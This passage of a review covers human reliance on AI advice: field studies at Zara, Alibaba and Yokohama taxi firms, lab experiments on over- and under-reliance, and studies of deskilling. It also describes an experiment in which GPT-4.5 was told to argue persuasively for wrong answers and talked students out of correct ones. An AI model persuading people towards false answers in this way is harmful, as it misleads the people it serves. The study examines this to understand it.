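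In the winter sale of 2010, managers followed 61.0% of the software's price recommendations in the 34 countries where Zara owned the stores and 46.4% in the 22 countries with franchises. Their pay rose with revenue, so they had good reason to follow software that increased it. Managers often cut prices that the software recommended leaving alone.

These overrides fit the rule of thumb managers used before the software arrived, which was to cut a price if the stock looked unlikely to sell out by the end of the sale. Each extra week that the stock would take to sell out raised the chance of an override by about one percentage point. A shop can earn more by keeping the price up and leaving some stock unsold, so the overrides look like under-reliance on the software, although the study doesn't show how much revenue each one gained or lost.

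Workload had opposite effects in the two groups. With one more price to set within a product group, managers in own-store countries became 2.6 percentage points more likely to override the software, while franchise managers became 1.5 points less likely. Overriding the AI can therefore sometimes save effort. A busy support worker can save effort by clicking on a suggestion, but a busy Zara manager could also save it by going back to the old rule and merging products into fewer price groups.

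In 2011 Zara began showing managers the revenue measure that the software was maximising, but this had no clear effect. In 2012 it added the manager's own result from the same week of the previous year, which made the measure easier to interpret. Adherence among franchise managers then rose by about 9.5 points relative to managers in countries where Zara owned the stores.

Adherence rose by 15.3 points among the franchise managers who had followed the fewest recommendations and fell by 4.7 points among those who had followed the most. Regression to the mean would produce the same pattern, so the average increase is more reliable than the difference between these groups. But the average increase was not measured in a randomized comparison, because every country got the new screen at once. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca don't rank managers by skill, and they point out that a manager who "followed"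 a price may already have had it in mind.

In Kohei Kawaguchi's field experiment with a vending machine company in the Tokyo area, an algorithm chose which drinks each machine should stock every week. Simulations suggested that this would raise revenue, but according to a summary by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2023), revenue didn't rise, because workers on average didn't follow the algorithm.

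According to an earlier summary, HKUST (2022), the workers had incentives to increase sales but told the researchers that the advice made more work for them. A worker might believe that a different drink would sell better but not think it worth the trouble of changing the machine, so low adherence of this kind isn't evidence of distrust. Workers became slightly more willing to follow the algorithm when it took their own sales forecasts into account, and the effect was larger for experienced workers.

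Workers with higher "regret" also followed the algorithm more. In research on such algorithms, regret usually means the revenue lost by not making the best choice. If Kawaguchi uses the word this way, workers who made worse choices on their own followed more of the advice, much as low-rated workers did at Alibaba.

#### Taxi drivers

The clearest results by skill come from Yokohama, where a technology company gave taxi drivers free access in December 2019 to AI Navi, an app that predicts where customers are likely to be and suggests a route. In *AI, Skill, and Productivity*, Kanazawa, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2022) analysed 62,309 searches for customers by 520 drivers. (This is Daiji Kawaguchi, not the Kawaguchi of the vending machine study.) They measured skill by how quickly a driver had found customers in the previous two months, after allowing for place and time.

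Using the app shortened searches by 5.1% on average. The reduction was 7.4% for the least skilled third of drivers, 6.1% for the middle third and close to zero for the most skilled third, although the last estimate is imprecise. The gap between the top and bottom thirds narrowed by 14%.

Drivers decided when to switch the app on, and they tended to do so when customers were scarce. Searches with the app therefore lasted longer on average (15.6 minutes) than searches without it (11.7 minutes). To correct for this, the researchers compared searches by the same driver, adjusting for district and hour. They got similar results when they predicted app use from where the previous passenger got out, which the driver doesn't choose.

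Luck in the skill ranking matters much less here than in the Alibaba suggestion trial. A driver who ranked high because of a lucky autumn would probably do worse in December, both in searches with the app and in searches without it.

With the app on, the more skilled half of drivers followed 64.1% of the suggested routes and the less skilled half followed 62.1%. Controlling for how closely drivers followed the routes hardly changed the difference in benefit, so skilled drivers didn't benefit less because they ignored the advice. The most likely explanation is that they already knew where to find customers, so the app often sent them where they would have gone anyway. Workers who follow a tool's advice equally often can therefore benefit from it by different amounts, even when none of them relies on it too much.

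The larger problem was that drivers rarely used the app. They switched it on for only 5.0% of searches, and 61% of drivers never tried it. The less skilled half used it about as rarely (5.2% of searches) as the more skilled half (4.8%). Using the app cut a less skilled driver's search time by 7%, but because these drivers used it in only about one search in twenty, having access to it cut their total search time by only around 0.4%.

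Kanazawa and colleagues suggest that drivers may not have noticed the benefit. The app saved a less skilled driver about one minute per search, while search times vary by many minutes for other reasons. A driver would need to record many searches with and without the app to see the difference, and drivers who never switch it on can't make that comparison. This under-reliance could last even among drivers who keep a share of every fare and have nothing against AI.

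### Supervising an AI agent

In August 2024 Alibaba tested having an AI talk to customers while a worker watched. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, report a randomized trial with 647 workers and 680,676 chats. The company gave 302 workers an AI agent that could handle standard requests by itself, while the other 345 kept handling every chat themselves. The trial ran for 17 days, after two weeks of normal work for comparison.

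Only 5.8% of the chats were suitable for the AI. A worker with the AI supervised these chats while serving other customers as usual. Software also monitored the AI's chats and handed one over to the worker if the AI couldn't handle the request or the customer seemed upset. Workers could also take over at any time.

Ratings fell by 0.412 stars in the chats the AI could handle and rose by 0.091 stars in the rest. Across all chats, the change in ratings was too small to distinguish from zero, and chats became about 3% shorter. Retrials, which this study counts over seven days, showed no clear change in either type of chat.

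Wang and colleagues think ratings rose in the remaining chats because workers could give them more attention. Workers with the AI left these chats slightly less often and spent about six seconds less away from each one. That is a small change, and handing over fewer than 6% of chats relieved workers of little work. When the researchers group the data by hour instead of by day, the gain in ratings shrinks to 0.058 stars, so its size is uncertain.

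To find out where the AI did badly, the researchers compared its chats with similar ones that control workers handled alone. They matched the chats on topic, the tone of the customer's first message, and characteristics of the customer and worker.

| What happened in the AI's chat | Number of AI chats | Rating (stars) | Retrials | Chat length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody took over | 3,874 | −0.858 | no clear effect | −48% |
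| Software detected a request beyond the AI's ability | 4,879 | no clear effect | no clear effect | +21% |
| Software detected an upset customer | 954 | −0.928 | +6.0 points | +50% |
| Worker stepped in unprompted | 1,362 | −0.524 | −3.2 points (p < 0.1) | +10% |

(The paper gives the changes in length as −64.6%, +19.1%, +40.8% and +9.5%. These are coefficients from a model of the logarithm of chat length, and the table converts them into percentages.)

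Upset customers gave the worst ratings, but they were a small group. Multiplying each change in rating by the number of chats shows that about two thirds of the total loss came from chats that no human took over. Better human takeovers would recover only part of the loss. Customers came back no more often after chats the AI finished alone than after human chats, so the AI seems to have solved their problems about as well. Wang and colleagues think customers simply disliked how it communicated.

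Whether workers relied on the AI too much in these chats depends on the measure. They were right to leave it alone if judged by retrials and speed, but many of them should have stepped in if the measure is customer ratings.

### Why late intervention worked poorly

When a request was too difficult for the AI, the software usually detected this early, and the worker could still solve the problem with no loss in ratings. Frustration took longer to build up, and the paper's averages imply that upset customers had about seven exchanges with the AI before a worker took over, compared with three or four in other takeovers. By then the worker had to calm the customer as well as solve the original problem.

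Workers also seem to have tried less hard with these customers. After taking over, they sent an average of 8.9 messages, compared with about ten in other takeovers, and asked for less information. They offered weaker solutions and took the initiative less often, though they showed as much empathy. Wang and colleagues relate this to learned helplessness, the theory that people stop trying when they come to believe their efforts make no difference.

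The evidence that workers gave up is fairly weak. One fewer message is unlikely to lower a rating by almost a full star. The researchers also note that workers contributed a smaller share of the exchanges in these chats (43%, against 60 to 65% in other takeovers), but this is mostly because the AI had already had so many. Workers themselves had nearly as many exchanges with the customer as in other takeovers (5.1, compared with 5.4 or 5.5).

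Alibaba's pay rules may have made it easier for workers to give up on a chat. The company normally adjusts a worker's pay per chat for quality, but it paid by volume alone for chats that the AI could handle, so a worker who thought one couldn't be saved had little financial reason to keep trying. The same rule applied whether the AI or a person handled the chat, so pay can't explain why workers did worse when they took over chats with upset customers than in other takeovers.

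A more serious problem is that the comparison selects AI chats in which the customer became upset. The matched chats began in a similar way, but many of those customers probably stayed calm. Some of the upset customers would also have become angry with a human worker and given a low rating. So part of the loss of 0.928 stars comes from selecting unhappy customers, and the trial can't show how much of the loss an earlier takeover would have prevented.

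Results were better when workers stepped in unprompted, but this comparison has a similar weakness. Workers chose which chats to take over and may have picked those they could still save. Alibaba could test the effect of timing directly by having the software hand over some randomly chosen chats at the first sign of customer annoyance.

Workers also rarely intervened unprompted, starting only 19% of the takeovers while the software triggered the rest. A worker supervising a chat has to notice that something is going wrong while also serving other customers, which is harder than checking two lines of suggested text before sending them.

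Wang and colleagues report no results by skill, but they do give the pre-trial ratings and workloads they used for matching. Workers who stepped in unprompted had an average rating of 3.30, almost the same as workers in the other groups (3.33 to 3.37), but they had been handling fewer chats at once (2.65 on average, compared with about 2.9). Having time to watch the AI may therefore matter more for early intervention than high ratings, but testing this would require randomly varying how many chats a supervisor handles.

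## Controlled experiments in which the right answer is known

Field studies record how often workers follow suggestions, but seldom whether those suggestions were right. In a controlled experiment, the researcher knows the answer to every question and often controls how good the advice is. The researcher can therefore count how often people reject good advice and how often they accept bad advice.

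### Two rates for right and wrong advice

Many of these experiments ask each question twice. The participant answers alone, sees the AI's advice and then answers again. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two rates for such data, which *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) restates as formulas. In words, they are:

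relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected after right advice / all wrong first answers that met right advice

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept despite wrong advice / all right first answers that met wrong advice

Under-reliance lowers the first rate and over-reliance lowers the second, so ideally both would be 100%.

Suppose two support workers each answer 100 yes-or-no questions about refund rules. Each gets 70 right alone, and the tool gets 80 right. Each agrees with the tool on 62 questions and keeps those answers. In the other 38 cases, the tool is right 24 times and the worker 14 times. Each worker switches to the tool's answer in 20 of these cases, but they switch in different ones.

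| | Worker A | Worker B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers corrected after right advice | 18 of 24 (75%) | 10 of 24 (42%) |
| Right answers kept despite wrong advice | 12 of 14 (86%) | 4 of 14 (29%) |
| Total adherence | 82% | 82% |
| Final accuracy | 86% | 70% |

Worker B does no better with the tool than without it. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) divides the rate at which people follow right advice by the rate at which they follow wrong advice. This ratio is 5.3 for Worker A and 0.6 for Worker B. A ratio below 1 means that a person follows wrong advice more readily than right advice.

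The rates leave out the six questions that both the worker and the tool got wrong, although a careful second look might have caught some of these errors. Answering first also makes people think, so participants may look more careful than they would at work, where a suggestion often appears before they have formed a view. When people see the advice immediately, researchers can measure only how often they follow right advice (1 − f in the probability model) and override wrong advice (d), as *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) does with judgments of used-car prices.

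### Recruiters with a better and a worse AI

For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 freelance recruiters for an hour each and asked them to choose candidates for a software job by mathematical ability alone. The 44 applications came from an international survey of adult skills whose participants had taken a maths test, so the right decisions were known. The first 12 applications were practice, with feedback after every decision. The other 32 came without feedback and counted towards a bonus of up to $20.

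Some recruiters worked without AI. The others had an AI that was right about 75%, about 85% or practically 100% of the time, and they knew how accurate theirs was. In the table, the figure for each AI is the average without AI plus that AI's estimated effect. The table leaves out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

| AI's accuracy | Recommendations followed | Correct decisions | Score from 1 to 10 | Seconds per application |
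|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72.3% | 7.08 | 20.2 |
| About 75% | 53.1% | 75.4% | 7.37 | 30.2 |
| About 85% | 73.9% | 74.4% | 7.16 | 18.8 |
| Over 99% | 84.9% | 84.8% | 7.84 | 18.8 |

Recruiters spent about 60% longer on each application with the 75% AI than with the 85% AI. Recruiters with the 85% AI took about as long as those with no AI, so the gap seems to reflect extra time spent with the poor AI rather than less effort with the good one. Dell'Acqua instead concludes that a good AI lets people become less attentive. The number of clicks, another measure of effort, didn't clearly differ.

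The finding that recruiters decided better with the worse AI is also weakly supported. The two groups' rates of correct decisions differ by one percentage point, which could easily be chance (p = 0.52). The gap comes close to the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.05 or 0.06) only on the ten-point score, which also rewards people for being confident when they are right. Ethan Mollick, a business professor quoted by Collins (2024) in *Human-AI collaboration*, writes that recruiters with high-quality AI decided worse than recruiters with none. The table shows that those with high-quality AI did slightly better, but the difference is not statistically significant.

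Recruiters who really had fallen asleep, and followed every recommendation of the 85% AI, would have been right about 85% of the time. They managed 74%. Because each decision was yes or no, the published averages imply how they treated each kind of recommendation. They followed about 78% of the right ones and 48% of the wrong ones. Per 100 applications, they rejected right advice about 18 times and accepted wrong advice about seven times, so under-reliance cost them more. (The same calculation for the 75% AI has recruiters accepting only about 5% of its wrong recommendations. That is hard to believe of people who make 28% of decisions wrongly on their own, so the follow rates deserve some caution.)

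Dell'Acqua's model, the theory behind the experiment, makes the strong assumption that a recruiter who makes an effort always reaches the right decision. Effort reduces the recruiter's payoff by C, so it is worthwhile only if the AI puts the chance that the candidate is good between C and 1 − C. With C at 0.2, the recruiter looks closely at a candidate with a 70% chance but accepts one with a 90% chance without checking. A more precise AI produces more of these confident predictions, so the recruiter checks less often, and overall accuracy can fall. But the recruiters who worked alone were right only 72% of the time, and when effort is that unreliable, people lose much less by skipping it.

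### A queue of waiting customers

The recruiters had no customers waiting. Snyder, Keppler and Leider (2026), in *Algorithm Reliance*, added a queue in a laboratory version of customer service, with roughly 400 participants according to the University of Michigan's *Do algorithm technologies improve efficiency?*

In an experiment by Snyder and colleagues, participants recommended a joke to each simulated customer who arrived at random. The screen showed how the customer had rated four jokes, and the participant picked one of eight others. One button revealed and selected the choice of an algorithm that used the same four ratings. Participants earned more when the customer liked the joke and when the wait was short. In the busy version, participants were told to expect 7.5 arrivals a minute, over five rounds of five minutes.

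Participants used the algorithm more when it was better and when the queue was busier. They chose better jokes than people without an algorithm when they had the better one, and slightly worse jokes when they had the worse one. Only participants with the better algorithm and a busy queue worked faster than people without an algorithm, although working faster would have benefited participants in every version. They also increasingly defaulted to the algorithm in later rounds.

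This could be a way of saving effort, but these participants also had more chances to learn. The screen showed what the last customer's joke had earned, and a busier queue meant more customers in the same time. *Algorithm Reliance Under Pressure* (2022), an earlier version of the paper, gives this as the reason the queue's effect grew over time. Because the better algorithm improved the choice of jokes, much of the growing reliance on it was probably warranted. The published summary doesn't separate the algorithm's good recommendations from its bad ones, so it is unclear whether participants also got worse at catching the bad ones.

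Workers at Alibaba did the opposite and used their tool less when they were busy. One likely reason is that choosing and submitting the algorithm's joke took two clicks and finished the job, whereas Alibaba's suggestions cover only the start of a chat.

### Information that the algorithm lacks

A support worker sometimes has information the tool lacks, such as news from a team meeting that a payment system is down. The worker should then overrule the tool on payment questions and follow it as usual on the rest. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, tested whether people make this distinction. Participants in an online experiment predicted demand for 20 products with the help of an algorithm's predictions.

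Mostly they didn't. They tended to average the two predictions, with the same weight every time:

final prediction = w × algorithm's prediction + (1 − w) × own prediction

A shop manager might predict sales of 140 for each of two products when the algorithm predicts 100 for each. For the first product, the manager knows that a local festival will bring 40 extra buyers. For the second, the manager is only guessing. If w is 0.5, both final predictions are 120. If the algorithm is right about everything except the festival, actual sales are 140 and 100, so each final prediction is off by 20. The manager relied too much on the algorithm for the first product and too little for the second, but the average weight of 0.5 makes this reliance look balanced.

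In the experiment, this habit raised prediction error by 20 to 61%. Ni and colleagues cite this study and the one with the queue as evidence that people may give algorithms too much weight, but people in this study also gave the algorithm too little weight whenever they had nothing to add.

Workers accept or reject a suggested reply rather than average it with their own, but they can make the same mistake by accepting 40% of suggestions whatever the topic. Their adherence would look steady and moderate, but they would still be following the tool in chats where they shouldn't.

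### Advice over repeated rounds

Dell'Acqua's recruiters did not become less accurate as they went on, which suggests that a run of good advice did not dull their scrutiny. Each AI helped about as much in the last 16 applications as in the 16 before. The extra time recruiters spent with the 75% AI fell from 12.5 to 7.8 seconds per application, with no loss of accuracy, so they had probably become more efficient.

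Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested this directly with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, a language model that is no longer available. In the first three of their four experiments, students answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with the AI, which had instructions to argue for a particular answer. In the first experiment, the AI argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth conversation, it always argued against the student's own answer.

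The 123 students in that experiment learned after each conversation whether their final answer was right. In the fifth conversation, the AI persuaded 95% of the students if it had always been right before, 80% if it had been right half the time and 61% if it had always been wrong. A second group of 128 students got no feedback, and the AI's record made no difference to them. It persuaded 90%, 88% and 89% in the same three conditions. These students trusted the AI from the start, and their acceptance didn't rise from round to round either, so exposure alone doesn't seem to have made them more trusting.

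The students had been unsure of the fifth question, which made them easy to persuade. The third experiment, with 420 students, assigned feedback at random and used a question each student had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%. The table gives the share of students who abandoned their right answer after talking to the AI.

| | AI right in the first four conversations | AI wrong in the first four conversations |
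|---|---|---|
| Feedback after each question | 67% | 21% |
| No feedback | 38% | 48% |

The difference between 38% and 48% could easily be chance. A run of good advice made students more willing to accept a bad answer, but only if they had found out that the earlier advice was good. Feedback therefore protected them from an AI with a poor record but left them more exposed to a rare mistake by an AI with a good one.

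For students who received feedback, deferring to the AI on the fifth question was sensible rather than careless, even though its advice was wrong. By design, every student had been confidently wrong about two of the first four questions, and these students had just learned of their mistakes and that the AI had been right all four times. With a tool that is usually right, deferring would correct more answers than it spoiled. This experiment could capture only the spoiled answers because the AI's last piece of advice was always wrong.

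The 67% figure is probably too high for a suggestion tool. Jones and colleagues also tested a version in which the AI gave its answer in one line, without argument. After the AI had given four right answers, with feedback, only 25% of students gave up their own right answer, and 6% did after it had given four wrong ones. Alibaba's two lines of text are more like this hint than like a model instructed to persuade.

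### Experts and novices

People with less expertise tend to follow more AI advice, both correct and incorrect. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared the tutoring decisions of experienced tutors with those of novices recruited through Prolific, a website where researchers find paid participants. The novices trusted the AI more. They were misled more often when it was wrong, but they also rejected less of its good advice, and the AI was right often enough that they were more accurate overall than the tutors.

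Radiologists show a similar pattern. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) summarises research finding that experienced radiologists are more likely to ignore correct advice, especially when it contradicts their first diagnosis, while novices are more easily misled by wrong advice. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), participants with less expertise in investing moved further towards the AI's advice on every measure of behaviour. Yet more expert participants rated the AI higher on moral trust, so stated trust can be a poor guide to how far people follow advice.

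Expert quiz players with AI help missed good advice in 3.9% of opportunities and accepted misleading advice in 1.7%, according to *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026). This suggests that experts tend to rely on AI too little, but if both figures are shares of the same total, the gap could also arise because an AI that is mostly right gives people many more chances to miss good advice than to accept bad advice. The two reliance rates avoid this problem because each has its own denominator.

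Dell'Acqua also reports that his results came mainly from experienced recruiters. They gained more than others from the 75% AI (0.29 points on the ten-point score, against 0.12) and less from the perfect one (10.9 percentage points more correct decisions, against 16.8). But given the published margins of error, both differences could be due to chance. The recruiters also rated their own experience, and without AI the experienced ones were right only slightly more often (73.2% of the time, against 69.9%), so they may have been more confident without being much better at the task.

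Knowing something about the question seems to help people recognise bad advice. In the first two experiments by Jones and colleagues, the first conversation was about a question on which the student felt sure. When these students disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 84% of the time when it was right (a relative AI reliance of 84%), but they still gave up their own right answer 57% of the time when it was wrong (a relative self-reliance of 43%). On questions where students were unsure, the AI's right and wrong arguments were about equally persuasive.

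These experiments make it less likely that the top workers at Alibaba did worse because they accepted too much bad advice. The experts in them erred at least as often by ignoring good advice as by accepting bad advice. But none of these experts had several customers writing to them at once.

How people handle a model's text may also show whether they rely on it too much. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) planted errors in a model's answers and recorded what participants did on screen. Participants who accepted few of the errors tended to read the task carefully first and to edit text after pasting it, while those who accepted many kept going back to the model's answers. Given this result, the large share of unedited suggestions at Alibaba is a mild warning sign of overreliance.

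### Remedies and what they cost

The best-known remedy for automation bias is to make people commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reviews the evidence and finds that such interruptions reduce the bias in one-off decisions more reliably than explanations do. But in a study of 373 people who judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, three interventions of this kind failed, particularly among participants who don't enjoy thinking hard.

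Answering first also means doing much of the work the tool is meant to save. At Alibaba, a worker who had to type a diagnosis first would probably lose more time than the few seconds the tool saved. A company could limit the requirement to the riskiest chats or to a random few.

Explanations take less time but often make over-reliance worse. In *AI Knows Best?*, written reasons from the AI helped people accept its correct suggestions but made them less likely to reject incorrect ones. *AI Watchdog* cites five earlier studies, with 731 participants, which found that explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking them took less effort than solving the problem alone. A link to the refund rule that settles the matter might be easy enough to check, but a paragraph of plausible argument wouldn't be.

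Warnings have a similar weakness. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* compared three remedies for over-reliance among 400 participants, who solved logic problems from a law school entrance test or estimated quantities from images. One group saw a permanent warning not to rely on the AI, another saw highlights on words where the model was uncertain, and a third got advice that implied the answer without stating it. According to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), each remedy reduced over-reliance in at least some versions, but people generally didn't get better at telling good advice from bad and instead became more sceptical of all of it. Some also felt more confident after a bad decision about whether to rely on the AI.

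Earlier work reviewed in *Is That Clear?* (2026) also suggests that people tend to dislike remedies that make them think carefully. This hardly matters in an experiment, but a support worker who dislikes the tool can ignore it altogether.

Dell'Acqua suggests that companies may sometimes do better with a lower-quality AI, or with one designed to keep people alert. The first option is unattractive on his figures, because replacing the 85% accurate AI with the 75% accurate one added 11 seconds to each application and raised correct decisions by only one percentage point, and the true gain may be zero.

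The two remedies that Balakrishnan and colleagues tested look more promising, because they helped people decide when to depart from the advice. Telling participants which information the algorithm used, but not how it worked, reduced prediction error by 25%. Steering them away from averaging and towards adjusting the algorithm's prediction only for what they alone knew reduced error by 34%. A support company could do the first fairly cheaply by listing what its tool takes into account, such as order details and earlier messages, and what it leaves out. The published summary doesn't include how much time either remedy takes, and workers would have to relearn the list whenever the tool changed.

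Feedback had large effects in the student experiments, but there the right answer was available immediately, which is rarely the case in customer service. Feedback should also include the tool's mistakes. Judging by the students whose AI had a perfect record, showing workers only how often the tool is right could make them more likely to accept its next error.

### What an hour in an experiment leaves out

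Experiments this short can show people learning how good an AI is, but not forming habits that take months of repetition. Dell'Acqua's recruiters spent an average of 10 to 16 minutes in total on the 32 applications that counted, and the students' five conversations lasted about 1.2 minutes each. At the software company, workers' adherence was still rising in the fifth month.

Rare errors are also hard to study because each participant sees few suggestions. If a tool is right 95% of the time, a participant who sees 32 suggestions will get 1.6 wrong ones on average, and about one participant in five will get none. Researchers therefore tend to use AIs that are wrong far more often, which gives participants good reason to stay alert. As a result, these experiments rarely show how people respond to one bad suggestion after hundreds of good ones, the situation that matters most in a mature support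 tool.

Hired participants also have different reasons to make an effort than people doing their regular jobs. The freelance recruiters wanted to satisfy a new client, and many said so. A support worker has a manager and bonus targets. Some of these pressures discourage checking, but a support worker also has more reason to learn where the tool fails, because the same kinds of problem come up every day. The experts in these studies knew their field but were new to the particular AI, whereas a top support worker after six months with the tool knows both. Short experiments can't show whether those months improve or worsen that worker's judgment.

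Most earlier research had observed people only once, so Chacon, Kausel and Reyes (2022), in *A longitudinal approach for understanding algorithm use*, had 401 people make financial predictions for 18 days. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), participants who used generative AI more often in daily life also relied more on its advice in the experiment, and few participants checked the answers they got. Regular use over a longer period may have made people rely on AI more, or people inclined to rely on it may have become regular users.

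## What workers can do when the AI is taken away

While a suggestion tool is running, a worker's results reflect both the worker's ability and the tool's help. Taking the tool away separates the two. Workers who have learned from the suggestions should keep much of their improvement, but if they have let the tool replace their own judgment, their results should fall, perhaps below where they started.

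### What a fall can mean

A worker may do badly without the tool for reasons other than lost skill. A recruit who had the tool from the first day may never have learned to diagnose a payroll fault, while a veteran may still know how but look less carefully after months of relying on the tool. To distinguish these cases, researchers need to compare workers with their own earlier results and with similar people who kept working without AI. They also need to check how workers perform after some time to readjust.

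| What has happened | Compared with own results before the AI | Compared with people who worked without AI | After some time without the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| The worker learned from the tool | Better | As good or better | Stays good |
| The worker never acquired the skill | No better | Worse | Improves only with practice |
| The worker lost the skill | Worse | Worse | Improves only with practice |
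| The worker has the skill but isn't using it | Worse | Worse | Recovers quickly |

Hardly any study makes all three comparisons, and even one that did would measure only how well people work alone, not how well they check advice. A worker who copes well without the tool may still send its bad suggestions without reading them once it is back.

### Support chats during software outages

The tool at the software company sometimes failed for a few minutes to a few hours. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used these outages, which they identified from the supplier's reports on its most serious failures, to see how workers managed without the tool. On 10 September 2020, for example, an engineer running a load test crashed the system, and the share of chats without suggestions rose from the usual 30–40% to almost 100%.

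The researchers compared the length of chats during outages with their length before workers got the tool. Workers who had had it for a month were not much faster during an outage than they had been before, but those who had had it for three months were faster. When the tool was running, chats became 10 to 15% shorter almost immediately and stayed that way. Whatever workers learned seems to have built up more slowly, over months.

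Workers who had followed many suggestions in their first month got faster during outages, but those who had followed few did not, even after long access to the AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think people learn by trying the suggestions. A worker who never sends a suggested recap or a warmer greeting doesn't find out that customers like it. In de Véricourt and Gurkan's model, too, people learn only about advice whose results they see. If this explanation is right, following suggestions closely can build a worker's ability instead of replacing it.

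The estimates are noisy, however, and suspiciously large. Chats during outages were 15 to 25% shorter than before the AI was introduced, which is 6 to 11 minutes off an average chat of 43 minutes. Workers saved only 4 to 6 minutes with the tool running. There is no obvious reason for people to be faster without the tool than with it, so the chats during outages were probably different in some way. Outages didn't affect workers at random. Some affected those who logged in after the crash but not colleagues who had signed in earlier, so some chats in these periods may still have had AI suggestions.

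The comparison between one month and three months has a similar problem, because the outages fell on different dates and affected partly different groups of workers. The workers who followed the most suggestions may also have been quick learners who would have improved anyway.

Chat length is the only outcome in this analysis, because the researchers had no data on whether each chat solved the problem. A worker who learned to end chats sooner would look the same as one who learned to solve problems faster.

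The analysis doesn't show how well the best workers perform without the AI, because it divides workers by adherence rather than skill. The most skilled third followed about as many suggestions as everyone else, so the results for high adherence can't be treated as results for the most skilled. We also can't tell from chat length whether the small losses of quality in Q5 disappeared when the tool was down.

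At Alibaba, workers' wording in chats without an AI suggestion showed no sign of learning. But that trial lasted only four weeks, and workers at the software company also showed little sign of learning after one month.

### Consultants after two data-science tasks

Support workers handle the same kinds of problems every day, so they have many chances to learn from a tool. But *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, reports an experiment on people who used AI for a few hours on unfamiliar work. In spring 2024, 573 consultants at Boston Consulting Group began the experiment and 487 finished. Half, chosen at random, could use ChatGPT with GPT-4 and were briefly trained to use it. The others were trained to use Google and websites where programmers answer each other's questions.

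Each consultant did two of three 90-minute tasks: cleaning up data with Python, finding the faults in a statistical analysis, and building a model to predict football results. The researchers designed the tasks so that ChatGPT couldn't solve them alone. Consultants with ChatGPT scored 49, 20 and 17 percentage points higher on the three tasks, respectively, than those without it. According to *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, an earlier version of the paper, consultants with ChatGPT came within 14 points of the company's data scientists on the coding task, while those without it were 63 points behind.

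Then, without ChatGPT, both groups answered five technical questions, such as how to filter rows in Python and how likely a coin is to land heads three times in a row. The consultants who had used ChatGPT did no better than the control group. The earlier version of the paper concludes that people retain little or no knowledge once the AI is gone, but the later version says only that there is no evidence of lasting knowledge.

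The later wording is better. The test had only five questions, and a consultant could answer the one about coins from school mathematics. The researchers didn't test knowledge beforehand, so they can't tell how much anyone learned. The control group had worked on the same tasks with help from ordinary websites, so equal scores could mean that neither group learned anything or that both learned about the same amount. Either way, the ChatGPT users did no worse than people who had worked without it, so the experiment isn't evidence that AI destroys skill.

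The consultants also became worse at judging the tool. Before the tasks, the two groups were about equally confident in ChatGPT. Afterwards, Wiles and colleagues asked how likely it was to solve several new problems, including four it couldn't solve. On those four, the people who had just spent a few hours using ChatGPT successfully put its chances 5 to 10 percentage points higher than the control group did. Successful use could also lead support workers to trust their tool too much and follow more of its suggestions, although they use their tool far more than these consultants used ChatGPT.

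### Endoscopists on days without AI

The best-known evidence that experts get worse comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen while the doctor looks. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

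Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that introduced AI software in late 2021. As part of a randomized trial, the centres then used the software on some days and not on others. The researchers compared examinations from the three months before the software was introduced with those from AI-free days in the three months after, leaving out each centre's first 100 examinations after the change. The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

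The days were randomized, but the before-and-after comparison was not, and much else changed between the two periods. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its national screening programme, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that doctors may have found less because they were busier or more tired. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation and changes in the mix of patients as possible explanations.

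Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex and still found that the odds of detecting an adenoma were 31% lower after the centres introduced AI. The adjustment doesn't account for workload or unrecorded differences between patients. Detection fell most at the two centres where it had been highest, which the researchers concede could be regression to the mean. That could explain why detection fell further at some centres than at others, but not why the average fell, since the four centres weren't chosen for their high rates.

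The results on days with AI are a stronger reason for doubt. With the software on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, also less than the 28.4% they found before they had AI. Budzyń and colleagues take this as a sign that earlier trials exaggerated the benefit of AI, because detection in their comparison groups had already got worse. But a heavier workload or a different mix of patients would also lower detection both with and without AI.

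Even if the AI did cause the fall, three months is a short time for doctors with an average of 27.6 years in medicine to lose a skill. Osmani suggests the doctors may only have changed their habits. In a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call this "skill reallocation". Doctors who count on the software to spot polyps (growths of any kind, including adenomas) may pay more attention to exposing every fold of the bowel and deciding what to do about what they find. That becomes dangerous if they don't change back when the software is off. In a reply printed with the letter, three of the study's researchers describe their work as a way of generating hypotheses and ask for proper trials.

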